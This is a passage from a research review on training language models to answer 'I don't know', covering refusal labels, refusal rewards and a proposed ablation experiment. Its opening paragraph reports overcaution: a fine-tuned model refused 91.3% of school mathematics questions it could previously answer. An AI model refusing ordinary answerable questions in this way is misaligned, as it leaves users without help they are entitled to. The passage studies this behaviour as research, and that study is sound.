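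However, a lenient cut-off doesn't prevent over-refusal on a new kind of question. *TruthRL* (Wei, Yang and colleagues, 2026) labels a question "I don't know" only if none of 256 sampled answers is correct, at T = 0.6 and top-p 0.9. A question that the model had a 1% chance of answering correctly on each attempt would avoid that label 92% of the time. Even so, a model fine-tuned on these labels refused 91.3% of the questions in GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, and got 2.4% right, down from 83.0% before training. The training questions came from CRAG, a set of factual questions, so the model had apparently learned to refuse in general rather than to recognise what it didn't know.

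Wei and colleagues use reinforcement learning with a reward of +1 for a correct answer, 0 for a refusal and −1 for a wrong answer. To test whether the 256-sample labels would improve this method, they changed the reward on questions labeled as beyond the model's knowledge, where a refusal received +1 and any other response −1. The average score, the percentage of right answers minus the percentage of wrong ones, fell from 25.6 to 23.2. They attribute the drop to the labels staying fixed while the model's knowledge changes during training. The labels did help when the basic reward treated refusals as no better than wrong answers, raising the score from 4.5 to 11.7.

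The reward for refusing works much like a cut-off. If refusing pays r and the model has a probability p of being right, answering pays p − (1 − p) on average, so answering is the better choice when p is above (1 + r)/2. They trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct with three values of r and tested it on CRAG:

| Reward for refusing | Answering pays above | Right | Wrong | Refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −0.5 | 25% | 57.7% | 26.9% | 15.4% |
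| 0 | 50% | 56.6% | 19.4% | 24.0% |
| +0.5 | 75% | 50.5% | 15.8% | 33.7% |

Raising the reward from −0.5 to 0 cut wrong answers by 7.5 points and right answers by only 1.1. The next step cut wrong answers by 3.6 points and right answers by 6.1. The paper recommends the neutral reward because it scored highest, but that result was likely because the score weighs right answers, wrong answers and refusals exactly as that reward does. A developer who considers a wrong answer much worse than a refusal might reasonably prefer the setting in the last row.

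### Refusals that depend on the prompt

In *Enhancing Reliability across Short and Long-Form QA via Reinforcement Learning*, Wang, Yang and colleagues (2025) trained a model on prompts, half of which included an instruction to reply "I don't know" to unanswerable questions. When they tested the model without the instruction, its accuracy on unanswerable questions dropped to zero. They recommend putting the instruction in the system prompt, the text that a developer places before every conversation.

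Refusals don't always need an instruction. Tjandra and colleagues trained and tested with prompts that never mention "I don't know". Cheng and colleagues fine-tuned on questions without such an instruction, and their model refused about 65% of the test questions. The training method could explain why Wang and colleagues got a different result. Supervised fine-tuning shows the model a refusal as the correct reply, whereas reinforcement learning can only reward replies that the model already produces sometimes. Without the instruction, Wang and colleagues' model may almost never have tried refusing, and so may never have been rewarded for it. Their rewards also came from known answers rather than agreement, so the result is about how refusals generalise, not how to label questions.

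The wording of the training target also affects refusals. Zhang and colleagues tested a variant of their method that trains the model to refuse outright instead of adding an expression of doubt to its answer. The resulting model refused a very high share of unanswerable questions, while the other fine-tuned models refused few.

### The missing experiment

No published study seems to have retrained a model after changing only the labeling temperature or only the labeling prompt. Tjandra and colleagues come closest with their short and long prompts, but switching between these also changes the training targets and the test.

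The experiment would be fairly cheap. A researcher could take an 8-billion-parameter instruction-tuned model and 10,000 questions, generate one standard response per question, and reuse those responses as targets throughout. That way, only the labels differ between runs. Fifty sampled answers per question are enough for seven sets of labels:

| Set of labels | Sampled answers | What it tests |
|---|---|---|
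| Baseline | Ten at T = 1.0 with the training prompt | |
| Repeat | Ten more with the same settings | Random label flips |
| Small N | Five of the baseline's ten | Sample count |
| Large N | The baseline and the repeat together | Sample count |
| Cool | Ten at T = 0.5 | Temperature |
| Hot | Ten at T = 1.2 | Temperature |
| Paraphrased | Ten at T = 1.0, each to a different wording of the question | Prompt |

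Each set of labels needs two versions. One keeps the baseline's cut-off, to show the effect of changing only the setting. The other moves the cut-off until the share of "abstain" labels matches the baseline's as closely as possible. At the baseline's cut-off, a lower temperature would produce fewer "abstain" labels and probably fewer refusals, so the second version is needed to tell whether the lower temperature also improves the choice of questions to refuse.

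With three training runs per version, this comes to 39 runs, since the baseline needs only one version. Tjandra and colleagues trained about 270 models just to choose their cut-offs. Sampling half a million 30-token answers would cost about $35 at the prices used earlier for 100,000 questions, not including the entailment calls.

The repeat set is the most important control because two models trained on labels from identical settings will still refuse somewhat different questions. A change of temperature or prompt matters only if its effect is larger than this difference. Three runs should be enough to see fairly small effects. For the semantic-entropy models with the larger entailment model, the standard deviation of the distance between runs was nearly always below 0.01, although those runs probably reused one set of labels and so didn't include label noise.

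The researcher should test every model on held-out questions from the same source, on a different factual dataset and on an unrelated subject, such as school mathematics. Each test should use the training prompt, a reworded version and a prompt with no instruction. It would help to report separately how many of the questions the model now refuses it used to get right and how many it used to get wrong, because a single score can hide a large change in both.

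Existing results suggest that changing the temperature with a fixed cut-off should clearly affect refusals, because it changes the number of "abstain" labels. When the share of "abstain" labels is matched, the differences between five, ten and twenty samples may be too small to notice for short answers, where Tjandra and colleagues found that counting exact strings worked about as well as counting meanings. The effect of paraphrasing is harder to predict, because paraphrasing can change which questions look uncertain and no training result addresses it directly.
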